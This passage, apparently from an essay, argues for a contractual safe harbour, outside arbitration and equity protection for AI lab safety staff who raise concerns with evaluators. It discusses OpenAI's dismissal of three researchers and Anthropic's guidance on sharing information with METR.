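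A rule that protected every disclosure an employee called safety-related would also protect people who leaked for money or out of spite. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives its model designs to a competitor. It may also have good reason to ban disappearing messages, which leave no record for either side to rely on. Korbak's point that such messages are standard practice in Silicon Valley is also fair, because they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone.

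These are reasons for clear limits on what staff can say, and a company could set those limits before a dispute. Anthropic partly did this in October, when it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Its employees therefore have a better idea of what they may tell METR. Korbak has called for clear rules of this kind on how staff may deal with auditors.

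### A guarantee that would be hard to fake

Any company can say that it welcomes criticism. A careless company would find it more expensive to accept three further terms.

**A written safe harbour** in the employment contract would list what staff may disclose and to whom. For example, it could let them discuss incidents, test results and monitoring with named evaluators, on an approved encrypted channel that keeps a record, but exclude model weights, designs and customer data. It could also let them go public if the authorities failed to act, as the EU directive does. A contract term is harder to change than a staff policy because the company would normally need the employee's agreement.

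If the company wanted to dismiss someone on its safety staff who had recently raised a concern, an outside arbitrator accepted by both sides would review the evidence in confidence and publish the conclusion. A company that dismissed only people who had really leaked secrets would win most of these cases, while one that used leaks as a pretext would lose many and so have more reason to refuse the arrangement. The hearing would need a deadline, perhaps 60 days, and the company could suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems in the meantime.

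OpenAI's promise in 2024 protected equity that had already vested, but current employees can also lose equity that hasn't. A researcher with $3 million of unvested equity might think a warning would carry a 20% risk of dismissal. Speaking up would then cost her $600,000 on average, not counting her salary. The company could give up its power to withhold the equity by having a trustee keep releasing it after a dismissal, unless an arbitrator found that she had broken a written rule. If she thought the arbitrator would wrongly side with the company one time in ten, the average cost would fall to $60,000.

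Each term is weak without the others. An arbitrator can't apply a rule that nobody has written down, and a researcher might not wait for the arbitrator's decision if she can't afford to lose her equity. The terms would also need to cover demotion and exclusion from meetings, since a company can silence someone without firing them.

OpenAI could still offer the three researchers such a hearing. An arbitrator could read the surviving messages, the policies then in force and the record of what OpenAI had authorised, without publishing any of it. If the arbitrator upheld the dismissals, OpenAI's account would be much more credible, and the company could tell its remaining staff which rule to follow.
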